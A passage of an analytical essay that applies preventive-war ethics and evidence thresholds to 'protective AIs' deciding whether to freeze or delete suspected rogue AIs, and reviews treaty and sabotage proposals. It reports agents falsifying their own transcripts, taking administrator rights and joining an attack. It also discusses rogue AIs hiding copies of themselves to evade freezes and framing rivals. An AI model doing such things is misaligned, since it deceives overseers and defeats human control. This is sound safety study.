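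The logs may be false. The agents learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained such substitutions. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, whereas Wijk and colleagues found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different records, and it is hard to tell which copy is authoritative.

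An AI that can falsify its own records might also falsify another AI's, leading a protective AI to strike an innocent rival. By 19 July agents held administrator rights on the system that contained the message board, and OpenAI copied the board for the investigators a day later. The investigators think it unlikely that anyone had altered the board, partly because the agents had little reason to, but an AI that wanted to frame another would have a reason. Logs are safer evidence when the suspect, the accuser and the protective AI cannot change them.

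A developer may shape an AI's character with the same tests that later serve as evidence of its intentions. This problem has no close equivalent among states, because a government can hide its weapons from inspectors, but the inspectors do not shape its character. OpenAI plans to make wider use of AI judges that discourage misaligned behaviour during training. This may produce a model that respects limits or one that avoids only the misbehaviour the judges can detect, and the judges will score both the same. Developers can keep some detectors out of training and reserve them for the protective AI, since a model cannot easily learn to satisfy a check that has never affected its rewards.

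## How strong the evidence must be

The probability that a flagged AI is rogue depends on how common rogue AIs are. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 AIs are rogue, and that a detector catches 99% of rogue AIs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, about as well as probes have done in favourable tests. It would flag about 10 rogue AIs and 100 honest ones. Only about 9% of the flagged AIs would be rogue, so a protective AI that deleted them all would destroy about ten honest AIs for every rogue one.

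### What a second test adds

The same calculation is easier to extend using odds. Before the test, the odds that a given AI is rogue are 1 to 999. A rogue AI is 99 times as likely as an honest one to set off the detector, so a flag multiplies the odds by 99, to about 1 to 10. A second flag, from a test with the same error rates, multiplies them by 99 again, to about 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%. Of the 110 flagged AIs, the second test again flags nearly all the rogue ones and only about one honest one.

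A second test helps this much only if it is fully independent, meaning that the AIs the first test misjudged are no more likely than others to be misjudged by the second. Suppose that a tenth of the 100 honest AIs that failed the first test do security work that looks malicious to any monitor, so the second test flags all of them. About 11 honest AIs then fail both tests, and the probability that an AI failing both is rogue drops from 91% to 47%. If half of the 100 do such work, it drops to 16%. If the second monitor is just a copy of the first, the probability stays at 9%. A guard therefore gains more from a second test of a different kind, such as searching for a hidden copy after reading the AI's internal states, than from a more accurate version of the first.

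Repeating a test creates the opposite problem. If the detector runs every day and its mistakes on different days are independent, it will flag 97% of honest AIs at least once in a year, and about 100 of them every day. A guard that monitors continuously needs a much lower rate of false alarms, or a response mild enough to use on about 100 honest AIs a day.

The chance that a flagged AI is rogue depends heavily on the share of all AIs that are rogue, which nobody knows. A single flag implies a 92% chance if one AI in ten is rogue, but a 0.1% chance if one in 100,000 is. The share also differs between groups. The great majority of the OpenAI agents that had spent hours on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, so a flag on one of them would have been close to conclusive. A flag on an agent answering customers' questions with the same model would mean much less. American analysts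 based their starting assumption about Iraq largely on the surprise of 1991, and a guard could make the same mistake by basing its estimate on a single escape.

### A rule for deciding

A probability of 9% may be plenty for one measure and far too little for another. Posner and Sykes, two law professors, have modelled the choice for states: in *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum* (Posner and Sykes, 2004) they argue that under certain conditions the law of self-defence might properly extend to preemptive force against "rogue" states. A simple rule for a protective AI needs six quantities:

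- *q* is the probability that the suspect is rogue and will commit a breach if nobody stops it.
- *e* is the strike's effectiveness, the chance that it prevents the breach.
- *L* is the loss from a breach.
- *k* is the strike's own cost, including lost work and damage.
- *n* is the number of other AIs that might react to the strike.
- δ is the added chance that each of them defects because of it.

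The strike prevents an expected loss of *q* · *e* · *L*. It costs *k*, and it provokes *n* · δ further breaches on average, each with a loss of *L*. So the guard should strike only if

*q* · *e* · *L* > *k* + *n* · δ · *L*.

Dividing by *e* · *L* gives the evidence threshold, the lowest probability of guilt at which the strike is worthwhile:

*q* > *k*/(*eL*) + *n*δ/*e*.

All of the numbers below are illustrative. They assume a loss of 100 and a strike that works 80% of the time.

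| Measure | *k* | *n* | δ | Evidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, if no other AI reacts | 1 | – | 0 | 1.25% |
| Deletion, if 50 other AIs may react | 1 | 50 | 0.5% | 32.5% |
| Suspension, if the same 50 may react | 0.05 | 50 | 0.01% | 0.7% |

The first two rows differ only because of provocation, the fear that a strike on suspicion causes among other AIs. With these numbers, one flag (9%) is enough to suspend an AI but not to delete it, and two independent flags (91%) are enough for either.

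But passing the threshold shows only that deletion is better than doing nothing. The guard also has to compare deletion with suspension. If both work 80% of the time, suspension is always better, because it does less harm and provokes less. Even if deletion works 95% of the time, it prevents at most 15 more units of loss than suspension and provokes 24.5 more. On these numbers, a guard should never delete an AI that it can suspend, however sure it is that the AI is rogue.

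The weakest inputs are *n* and δ. If 10,000 AIs are watching instead of 50, and each suspension raises each one's chance of defecting by 0.01 percentage points, every suspension causes one extra breach on average. The threshold then rises above 100%, so no level of evidence would justify a suspension. A guard with a large audience has to keep its suspensions from causing almost any alarm, for example by restoring every innocent AI promptly and publicly.

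The evidence a guard requires before it strikes also affects δ. An honest AI has less to fear from a guard that strikes only after two independent tests than from one that strikes on a single flag. When a guard responds to a proven breach, δ may even be negative, because the response deters others. So the guard has to choose its threshold as a policy that other AIs can observe and react to, rather than work it out case by case as if δ were fixed.

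### The one percent doctrine

In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind reported Vice President Dick Cheney as saying that if there was even a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to treat it as a certainty in its response. The published 2002 National Security Strategy, as quoted in McMahan's *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, makes the milder claim that the case for acting early grows with the size of the threat.

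The decision rule gives the same result without provocation. The threshold for deletion is 1.25% at a loss of 100 and 0.0125% at a loss of 10,000. Once the loss passes 1,250, the threshold falls below 0.1%, the share of rogue AIs in the opening example. A guard that followed the rule would then delete all 10,000 AIs without testing any of them.

Provocation keeps the threshold from falling below its second term, *n*δ/*e*, which does not contain *L*. If the provoked breaches are as bad as the one the guard fears, a larger *L* raises the expected harm of striking as well as of not striking. With 50 other AIs and a δ of 0.5%, the threshold for deletion is at least 31.25%, however bad the breach.

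A defender of the doctrine can answer that the losses may not be equal. The suspect might be able to take over the world, while the AIs frightened by the strike can only steal computing power. If a provoked breach does 1% as much harm as the one the guard fears, the floor drops to 0.3%. So the rule can still recommend deletion on very weak evidence when one suspect is far more dangerous than all the others.

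The stronger objection to striking on a tiny chance of a huge loss is that estimates of such small chances are mostly guesses. A detector that is wrong 1% of the time cannot separate a suspect with a one-in-8,000 chance of being rogue from one with a one-in-800 chance. If the guard multiplies these guesses by the size of the possible loss, whoever describes the largest loss decides which AI it deletes. Cheney's rule of treating a 1% chance as a certainty adds a second error, because the guard would ignore any further evidence. If it acted on a hundred separate suspicions of 1% each, it would be wrong about 99 of them on average, and it would have no reason to look for the one that was right.

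### A licence that everybody holds

The decision rule assumes that only the guard uses it. In *Preventive War*, the philosopher David Luban (2004) asks what happens when every state is permitted to wage preventive war. The simplest version of this permission lets a state go to war whenever fighting now is better for it than waiting until an attack is imminent. Luban rejects that version because he judges moral norms by what would happen if states mostly followed them.

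One of his reasons is that a wider permission to strike first allows more wars. He notes that even Henry Kissinger, who did not generally oppose war, warned in 2002 against making prevention a principle open to every nation. Under such a principle, India and Pakistan would each have had grounds to attack the other whenever the moment seemed favourable, and so would the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

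The additional wars that would be allowed if preventive war were permitted are also the hardest to judge. Reasonable people disagree about remote threats, and people rarely think well when the stakes are very high. Even the leaders of a threatening state may not know what they will want in a few years. Once a preventive war has begun, nobody can find out whether the threat was real.

The permission also creates new threats. If each of two rivals may attack on its own estimate of the risk, and neither can predict the other's estimate, each becomes a danger to the other and so a legitimate target. Luban's last objection is that governments will exaggerate threats in bad faith. He considers it weaker than the others, because they apply even to honest governments.

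The same reasoning applies to protective AIs once there are several. Suppose two countries each run one, and both use the decision rule with a threshold of 32.5%. Each is a powerful AI that might one day strike the other, so each has to estimate the probability that the other will. If either estimate rises above the threshold, the rule recommends a strike, and the other AI, knowing this, raises its own estimate.

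Luban does accept a narrower permission for a state to fight a preventive war against a rogue state, which he identifies by its militarism, an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on that ideology, and a growing ability to carry out its threats. Only the state in danger may do so, not third parties on its behalf. The danger must be an armed attack on its people's basic rights. A threat to prosperity does not count, because counting it would have justified Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor.

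For rogue states, Luban also redefines an imminent attack as one that is probable enough, with 80% as his example, whether or not it will come soon. He warns that a state could call almost any hostile neighbour an imminent threat by adding up the risk over many years. If the chance of an attack is 10% in each year, the chance of at least one attack passes 80% after a little more than 15 years. But a 10% yearly chance suggests that the neighbour probably does not intend to attack. The cumulative figure mostly reflects the chance that circumstances will change, for example through an accident or a new government.

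For a protective AI, this means that *q* should describe the suspect as it is now. A guard that added up small monthly risks over many years would condemn nearly every AI, including AIs that their companies would retire long before those years were up. But the cumulative risk is real, and a guard that may never get another chance to act cannot ignore it. Because this risk builds slowly, the guard can respond with gradual measures, such as limiting what the AI can reach, and test the AI again each month.

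Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, disputes the claim that a general permission leads to more wars. He argues that results from the repeated prisoner's dilemma prove that it need not, citing the success of Tit-for-Tat, a strategy that cooperates until the other side defects and then defects in return. But Tit-for-Tat strikes only after a defection, so its success is better evidence for enforcement than for prevention. It also does badly when players misread each other's moves, because a single mistake can start a long exchange of retaliation, and a guard acting on suspicion would misread other AIs quite often.

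Dipert is more persuasive when he argues that the morality of preventive war depends on how well a state can know the threat. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius allowed such wars only on "moral certainty" of a future attack. Dipert asks for strong and objective reasons to believe that the threat is grave, that an attack will come, that it will be unjustified, and that waiting will seriously raise the risk. With AIs, it is easy to forget the question of whether the attack would be unjustified, but an AI that prepares to leave may be responding to a breach by humans.

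### Harming someone who has done nothing

The rights-based objection would hold even if the guard's probabilities were perfectly accurate. On this view, attacking someone wrongs them unless they have made themselves liable to attack by doing something that removes their normal protection against harm. McMahan illustrates the problem with a five-year-old boy who torments animals but has committed no crime, and whose genes give him a more than 99% chance of becoming a serial killer, whatever treatment he receives.

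McMahan thinks it may be permissible to quarantine the boy for life to protect other people. This would override his rights and still wrong him, so society would owe him compensation, perhaps including great efforts to make his life as normal and happy as possible. Killing him would be impermissible unless nothing else could work. Under the decision rule, a 99% probability would be more than enough to justify deleting an AI.

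Training may make an AI likely to break its agreement one day, even though it has kept every term so far. Such an AI is in much the same position as the boy. A better test does not answer the objection, because the objection is about what the AI has done.

McMahan also describes cases where someone can become liable before attacking. In one, a husband holds his wife captive for two days before he leaves on military service, and she has good reason to believe he will kill her. The captivity alone would not justify killing him, but together with the threat to her life it does. His offence matters because it shows the danger and also adds to it. McMahan notes that tax fraud would not have had the same effect. For an AI, hiding a copy of itself on a stolen server is the relevant kind of offence because it makes a later escape easier, while misreporting its electricity use is not.

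In another case, a patient who will soon be paralysed learns that an enemy has worked out in his diary how to kill him while he is helpless. The police do not believe the patient, and he has nowhere else to go. McMahan thinks that the planning makes the enemy liable, much as conspiracy laws punish people for agreeing on a crime before anyone commits it. He then changes the case so that there is no diary and the enemy has only formed the intention, and concludes that the intention alone can be enough. He admits that this view is unorthodox, since criminal law does not punish bare intentions. He adds that an infallible detector of intentions, an "intentionometer", would profoundly change the moral and legal status of preventive defence. Without such a device, the evidence is almost never strong enough.

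An investigator with a saved copy of an AI can come closer to measuring its intentions than anyone can with a human. The investigator might replay a situation a thousand times and find that the AI breaches its agreement in 400 runs. But that shows a disposition, which McMahan does not accept as grounds for liability. Nearly all soldiers are disposed to fight in unjust wars if ordered to, and Stanley Milgram's experiments suggested that most people would hurt a stranger on the orders of an apparent authority. So the replays can help a guard decide how closely to watch an AI or whether to keep it out of tempting situations, but on McMahan's account they do not make the AI a legitimate target.

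McMahan worries that a preventive war mostly kills soldiers who know nothing of their leaders' plans, some of whom would have left the army before any attack. This worry applies even more directly to a strike on every running copy of a model, which hits thousands of instances when perhaps one has formed a plan. Because the instances share weights, we can infer more about the others from one instance than we can about a soldier's comrades from one soldier, but the instances have not all done the same thing.

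Dipert distinguishes the decision to strike from the strike itself. For him, well-grounded beliefs can make the decision right, but the strike is justified only if those beliefs are also true. On this view, a guard that suspends an honest AI on good evidence has made a reasonable decision but still wronged the AI. The guard deserves no blame, but humans owe the AI restoration and some compensation for lost time.

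### If an AI can be wronged

All of this assumes that an AI can be wronged, and nobody knows whether it can. If it cannot, the rights-based objection no longer applies to the AI, but its owners and customers still have claims, and their losses belong in *k*.

Uncertainty about moral status can enter the rule as an extra cost. Let *h* be the harm of striking an innocent AI, multiplied by the probability that the AI has the relevant moral status. The guard pays this cost only if the suspect is innocent, so the term is (1 − *q*) · *h*, and the threshold becomes

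*q* > (*k* + *n*δ*L* + *h*)/(*eL* + *h*).

The next table uses the earlier numbers for 50 watching AIs and assumes that suspending an innocent AI harms it one hundredth as much as deleting it.

| Expected harm of deleting an innocent AI (*h*) | Threshold for deletion | Threshold for suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.5% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 70% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 11.7% |

A modest chance that AIs matter morally therefore greatly increases the evidence needed to justify deletion, but hardly changes the evidence needed for a short suspension. If deleting a being with full moral status is ten times as bad as the breach, a 10% chance that the AI is such a being gives the third row of the table. A guard does not need to settle whether AIs matter morally before it suspends a process for an hour, but it should be much more reluctant to delete one while that question is open.

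In this calculation, if the loss from a breach is a million, adding even 1,000 for the harm to an innocent AI changes the threshold for deletion by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A believer in rights will object that such calculations let a large enough danger to others cancel anyone's protection. McMahan takes a middle position, allowing the danger to override the rights of the innocent only when holding back would be disastrous from an impartial point of view, which he thinks will rarely be true.

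Moral status also covers both whether a strike can harm an AI's interests and whether the AI is responsible for its conduct. Like a small child, an AI might have interests without being responsible for what it does. It could then never be liable in McMahan's sense, so every strike against it would be a quarantine, and much of the responsibility would lie with the developer who trained it. An AI that understands its agreement and knowingly decides to break it has a weaker complaint when a guard stops it. Some of the features that would give an AI a claim to fair treatment would therefore also make it answerable for a plan to defect.

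### A ladder of measures

Courts and police have long matched the strength of the evidence to the severity of the measure. American police may briefly stop every driver at a sobriety checkpoint without suspecting any of them. They need reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts and more than a hunch, to stop a particular person, and probable cause to arrest someone. A plaintiff in a civil case wins on the preponderance of the evidence, meaning the claim is more likely true than not. A court needs clear and convincing evidence to confine a mentally ill person as dangerous, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict someone of a crime.

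The law gives few of these standards a number. In a survey from the early 1980s, American federal judges on average put reasonable suspicion at roughly 30%, probable cause at a little under 50%, clear and convincing evidence at about 75% and proof beyond reasonable doubt at about 90%. A ladder for protective AIs could borrow these figures:

| Measure | Evidence it should require | Rough probability |
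|---|---|---|
| Extra tests and closer monitoring | None, if every AI faces them | Any |
| Freeze of up to an hour, with the AI's state saved | One flag from a detector that humans have tested | 1–10% |
| Freeze of some days, or loss of network access | Reasonable suspicion, with facts about this AI in particular | 30% |
| Seizure of weights, accounts and records | Probable cause | 50% |
| Suspension for months | Clear and convincing evidence | 75% |
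| Deletion or destruction of hardware | Proof beyond reasonable doubt of a serious breach that has already happened | Above 90% |

The higher rungs require stronger evidence than the decision rule does because a guard's probabilities will probably be too confident, as the analysts' were over Iraq, and because the guard will apply its rule thousands of times, so a small bias will harm many AIs. The possible harm to an innocent AI also raises the threshold for deletion far more than for a freeze. The last rung requires a breach, which rules out a purely preventive strike. Even after a breach, deletion makes sense only if keeping the weights in sealed storage would be dangerous.

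Legal standards concern the kind of evidence as well as the amount. Philosophers of law discuss a stadium where 900 of 1,000 spectators climbed the fence without paying. A spectator picked at random is 90% likely to have climbed the fence, but most lawyers would not fine a person on that figure alone, since it gives no information about what that person did. Similarly, a guard might learn that 90% of the instances of some model misbehave when they receive impossible tasks. That is a good reason to freeze all of them until someone fixes the tasks, but it should not be enough to justify deleting a particular instance. For that, the guard should have a log or message from that instance, or a copy of it.

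A freeze at a low threshold is useful mainly because it gives the guard time to collect such evidence. With the figures from the opening example, the guard would freeze 110 AIs for an hour and run the second test on each. If the tests are independent, about 11 would stay frozen and 99 would resume. OpenAI's rule that staff must pause suspicious activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes is roughly similar, because the pause is the default and lifting it requires evidence.

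Each level of intervention needs a time limit, and a protective AI should need new evidence to extend it. Otherwise, the AI could make a one-hour freeze permanent by renewing it every hour. If a second monitor built on the same model repeats the original flag, that does not count as new evidence.

The ladder works poorly when the guard cannot freeze the suspect AI, for example because it runs on a server abroad. The milder rungs are then unavailable, and the guard may have to chobetween destroying the machine and doing nothing. It should first ask whoever operates the server to suspend the AI, which will often be enough. If that fails, requiring 90% certainty before stopping an irreversible disaster seems too strict, but requiring only 10% would let the guard destroy other people's property on the basis of a single flag. It seems right to require both McMahan's condition, that holding back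 would be disastrous from an impartial point of view, and evidence that makes guilt at least more likely than not. People who accept the ladder could still reasonably disagree about that threshold.

### When a pause does harm

The 0.7% threshold for suspension assumes a cost of 0.05, which fits an AI that can be offline for an hour with little disruption. If the AI schedules operations at a hospital, the cost might be 5, and the threshold rises to 6.9%. If nobody can replace it for a month and the cost is 20, the threshold is 25.6%. The operator can lower these costs and thresholds by keeping a simpler system ready to take over, so the threshold depends partly on the operator's preparation rather than on the suspect.

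A freeze may also make the AI miss a deadline on which a payment depends. The agreement should extend the deadline by the length of the freeze. An honest AI then has less reason to resist a guard that has frozen it by mistake.

Some rogue AIs would be ready for a freeze. An AI with a hidden copy could instruct the copy to act whenever the original falls silent, so the freeze would trigger the breach it was meant to prevent. If this cuts the effectiveness of suspension from 80% to 20%, the threshold quadruples to about 2.8%. That is still low, but the guard would do better to search quietly for copies first, if it can watch the suspect closely in the meantime.

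Attackers can also exploit a low threshold. If one flag is enough to freeze any AI, a rogue AI can remove a rival by causing a single flag, and the most useful rival to remove is the protective AI. Nobody should be able to freeze a protective AI until another is ready to take its place. Many false alarms may also occur at once, for example when an update to the detector makes it wrongly flag every AI that writes legal documents. Capping the number of simultaneous freezes, and having humans inspect the detector before any more AIs are frozen, would limit the damage.

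### Measures that need more than evidence

Even certainty that an AI is rogue may not justify a strike. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assumes that a rogue AI has spread or will soon spread around the world, and that the authorities have concluded it poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat. He then assesses which measures with global reach the United States could carry out alone and at short notice, and his assessment is discouraging. He told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

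The most extreme option is to detonate nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Near the pulse's peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, an exposed wire one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, which could destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field about tenfold, and large data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings. Vermeer estimates that strongly covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The pulses would badly damage the power grids that people need to survive and to fight back. The detonations would also look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might respond with their own weapons.

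Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but a capable AI could work around most ways of doing it. The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, so an American government might be able to close most of the root servers quickly. But many other servers keep local copies of the records, and an AI can use numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove it, without the internet to coordinate the work.

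Vermeer considers AI tools somewhat more promising, though speculative. One idea is "digital vermin", self-copying programs that would break into computers, modify themselves to survive there and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Another is a hunter/killer AI, which could use whole data centres while the rogue had to steal its computing power. But the restrictions that kept the hunter/killer AI under human control might also make it too weak to defeat the rogue.

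In the decision rule, these measures fail because *k* is enormous and *e* is small. Suppose that a pulse attack does 60 units of harm and has a 30% chance of stopping a breach that would do 100. Even if the suspect is certainly rogue, the attack prevents an expected loss of only 30, so no amount of evidence would justify it. It could be worthwhile only if the breach would do more than twice as much harm. One of Vermeer's conditions for using such an attack is that it hurts the AI's plans more than it hurts humanity's efforts to survive.

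If the authorities can identify specific targets, Vermeer thinks that other responses, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres or a region, would probably be better. If such a cut does 2 units of harm and works 90% of the time, the threshold is 2.2% before allowing for the risk of provocation. This option exists only while people can still locate the AI. Vermeer urges governments to agree on local and national responses before a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, run four times, in which participants playing the US National Security Council's senior members had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

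## Who should authorise a strike

An evidence threshold does little to restrain a protective AI that judges for itself whether the evidence meets it. The same is true of states. In 2003 the United States collected intelligence on Iraq, judged it and acted on it, and no outside body could penalise the mistake afterwards. *The Preventive Use of Force* proposes a procedure that would have changed this.

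### A case before and a review after

Under the proposal, a state that wants to use preventive force first signs a contract with a diverse group of other states. It then puts an evidence-based case to the UN Security Council and agrees to let an impartial body check afterwards whether its statements were accurate and the force was proportionate. The state faces penalties if the body finds against it, and states that opposed the action face penalties if the review shows they were wrong. If the Security Council blocks the action, the state can take its case to a coalition of democracies, which holds its own hearings before and after any use of force.

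A powerful state might agree to pay compensation and then refuse. To prevent this, the state could place assets in escrow beforehand, as in the 1981 agreements that ended the US–Iran hostage crisis. A permanent member of the Security Council might also veto a finding against itself. The Council could avoid that by deciding in advance to treat votes on the review body and its report as procedural, because these votes need nine of the fifteen members and no member can veto them. Article 51 of the UN Charter is much weaker than these arrangements. It lets a state that has used force in self-defence report on its own conduct and attaches no consequences to an unfavourable report.

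Penalties on both sides also create an evidence threshold. Suppose a member of a panel loses *A* for approving a strike on an innocent AI and *B* for blocking a strike on a rogue one. If the probability that the suspect is rogue is *q*, approving costs the member (1 − *q*) · *A* on average and blocking costs *q* · *B*. The member does better to approve if

*q* > *A*/(*A* + *B*).

Equal penalties give a threshold of 50%. A threshold of 90%, which suits deletion, requires the penalty for a wrongful strike to be nine times the penalty for a wrongful refusal. The threshold also depends on how often the review catches each error. If it catches every wrongful refusal but only half of the wrongful strikes, perhaps because nothing remains of the AI to examine, the same nine-to-one penalties give a threshold of about 82%. A wrongful refusal is easier to notice because a breach follows it.

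### Objections to the scheme

*A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (Lee 2005) objects that force is generally not a last resort if the expected aggression has not begun. Lee also argues that the body hearing the case would not be a real court, and that the chance of it slowly becoming one would not give states a legal basis for intervening now. He doubts that the proposal could be justified by Walzer's idea of a "supreme emergency", which permits breaking the rules of war under an extreme threat. Walzer applied the idea to how states fight, not to whether they may go to war, and he had in mind a greater harm than that threatened by the weapons of mass destruction at issue.

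Buchanan and Keohane's reply, *Justifying Preventive Force* (2005), defends their view that preventive force can be justified if the decision comes from an appropriate institutional process. A good process can catch mistaken evidence, but a war started early is still not a last resort. Lee's objection is weaker against a protective AI that can freeze a suspect, because a freeze leaves every other remedy available. His point about courts is also easier to answer, since most AIs run on servers in countries that already have courts.

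Banta (2018), in *Grasping neither war nor peace*, argues that the scheme overlooks what happens after a war. He thinks the occupation of Iraq would probably have gone much the same way even if the 2003 invasion had met all the scheme's conditions, with confirmed weapons, wide support and an American promise to accept the review. Research on rebuilding states suggests about 20 soldiers for every 1,000 residents, or roughly 500,000 for Iraq, and the United States never had 200,000 there. Announcing a force of 500,000 would have looked like a plan for conquest, so even an honest government would have gone in with too few. The looting and the insurgency followed largely from the collapse of the Iraqi state, which a panel could not have prevented by checking the evidence.

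Banta's counterfactual is necessarily speculative, and proponents of the scheme could require a post-war plan as part of the case. That would be a sensible requirement for AIs too. If a protective AI deletes a system that runs a power grid, the harm depends mainly on what replaces it, so whoever requests a long suspension should name the replacement and say who will run it. A one-hour freeze needs little such planning.

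According to Banta, other critics think the scheme would need something close to a world government to bind powerful states, and Luban mainly objects that the institutions do not exist. But the philosopher Henry Shue thinks such a regime could do much to relieve the mutual fear of surprise attack.

### Consent in advance

Buchanan and Keohane later abandoned their proposal for a fallback coalition of democracies. They concluded in *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* that Russia and China would probably see such a coalition as a military alliance against them, and that the backlash could outweigh any gain in the quality of decisions. A prominent proposal for a "concert of democracies" would also have forbidden its members to use force against one another, exempting them from the interventions they authorised. A group of AI companies that let their protective AIs strike only outsiders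 would invite the complaint that it, too, exempted its own members.

Buchanan and Keohane preferred a contract that a democratic government signs while it is still in power. The contract names the states that may intervene on that government's territory and the events that would allow them to, such as a violent coup. A legitimate government can revoke the contract at will, but people who have seized power unlawfully cannot. The Security Council could cancel it by a procedural vote. Buchanan and Keohane designed the contract to protect young democracies and stop atrocities, so it does not answer Lee's objections to preventive war.

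Advance permission suits AIs rather well. A company could authorise a protective AI to freeze its systems if, for example, an agent copies itself to an undeclared server. The protective AI would then act with the owner's permission, which avoids most of the legal trouble that Barten and Martin describe. The company could withdraw permission at any time, but a cancellation would not count if it came from an AI that had taken over the company's accounts. Since a protective AI might be unable to tell who sent a cancellation, the contract could require two officers to confirm it in person. The arrangement does not help if an owner refuses to sign.

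### The "Protective Actions" article

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has drafted a treaty that would permit military strikes. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want the United States and China to lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of the computation used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Article XII, "Protective Actions", covers responses to violations. It targets states and other actors that build superintelligence, and does not deal with AIs that break agreements.

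The draft allows a state to act on "credible evidence" that an actor "is conducting or imminently intends to conduct activities aimed at developing or deploying ASI". The state's measures can include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware, but they must be necessary and proportionate. The draft sets no probability for "credible" and does not require anyone else to assess the evidence before the state acts.

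The word "imminently" also applies to the banned activity, not to the disaster the treaty is meant to prevent. A banned training run may be about to start but still be years away from producing anything dangerous. A strike against a country that has not signed is therefore usually preventive, although Article XII describes it as preemptive self-defence under Article 51. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2025, whose legality is disputed.

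States should take Protective Actions only as a last resort, after steps such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. But this rule does not apply in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and the acting state decides whether it is in one. Since the article justifies early action by the speed of the threat, a government could present almost any case as an emergency.

The acting state must publish a statement of the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The statement need not contain the evidence, and the state may delay publication until security permits. The action ends once the coalition certifies that the activity has stopped, the target verifiably gives up its chips, or the acting state announces that the threat has passed. The acting state may not occupy territory permanently or use the action as a pretext for changing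 a government.

An Executive Council then reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the council initially consists of the United States and China and governs by unanimous consensus. If that rule applies to reviews, the council cannot rule against either country without that country's vote. An earlier text, If Anyone Builds It's *Article XII*, made the council report to a conference of all the parties, which the newer version leaves out. The newer version also provides no compensation for a state attacked by mistake, and it tells other parties not to retaliate against "measured" actions.

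Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks it needs to survive. They would rather state the threat openly, to strengthen deterrence and let the treaty limit force. They also hope that quick procedures will persuade states to wait. A state accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. These points are reasonable if the alternative is no rules, but the acting state would still collect the evidence, decide that it is good enough and carry out the strike, as the United States did in 2003. When Scher and colleagues published the paper in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still saw no political will for such an agreement.

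### Sabotage without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think that rival states already deter one another without any treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that bids for AI dominance threatens its rivals whether it keeps control of its AI or loses it, so they expect the rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals would start with espionage and covert tampering with training, then move to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, and finally to missiles. Moving a huge data centre underground to protect it would take several extra years and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies could still get in.

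Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that rivals keep the standoff stable by making clear how they would escalate and by building large data centres far from cities. They also suggest that rivals install joint off-switches and accept inspections, perhaps by AIs that report only whether a site is building something forbidden.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that mutual sabotage may be the default, and that the threat alone might make countries police themselves. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) goes further and doubts that a treaty on superintelligence would need strong enforcement. If leaders understand how dangerous a race is for everyone, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and fear of the conflict a race would cause may be enough. That depends on all the leaders sharing this belief, and Scher and colleagues keep force available because some may wrongly think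 a recklessly built superintelligence would be beneficial.

Under mutual sabotage, a project has to expect an attack if any one rival finds it too dangerous. If four rivals watch a harmless project, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it a threat, the chance that at least one sabotages it is about 34%. Covert sabotage also makes the deterrent threat less clear. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training is unpredictable enough to hide an attack, but a government that mistakes sabotage for a software bug learns nothing about what its rivals will tolerate. It may also mistake a bug for sabotage and retaliate. Tampering with training data could even make an AI more dangerous than it would otherwise have been.

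| | *The Preventive Use of Force* | Scher and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the evidence first | The Security Council, or a coalition of democracies | The acting state | The acting state |
| What the striker publishes | Its evidence, before acting | Its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping | Nothing, if the sabotage is covert |
| Who reviews the strike | An impartial body | The Executive Council | Nobody |
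| Who can face penalties | Those who acted or blocked action wrongly | Those who acted wrongly, if the council agrees | Nobody, though the target may retaliate |

A different kind of treaty would try to make war itself less normal before a superintelligence arrives. In *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, Carayannis and Draper (2022) worry that a state might use a superintelligence to fight for world domination, or that the AI might fight for domination on its own behalf. In *The challenge of advanced cyberwar and the place of cyberpeace*, they add that one country might attack another to stop it from building a superintelligence first (Carayannis and Draper, 2023). Their peace treaty would also restrain attacks on a superintelligence that is not malign, which could make a peaceful AI less afraid and so less likely to strike first. But somebody would still have to decide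 whether the AI was malign, and the treaty would protect it least when its intentions were in doubt.

### Three separate jobs

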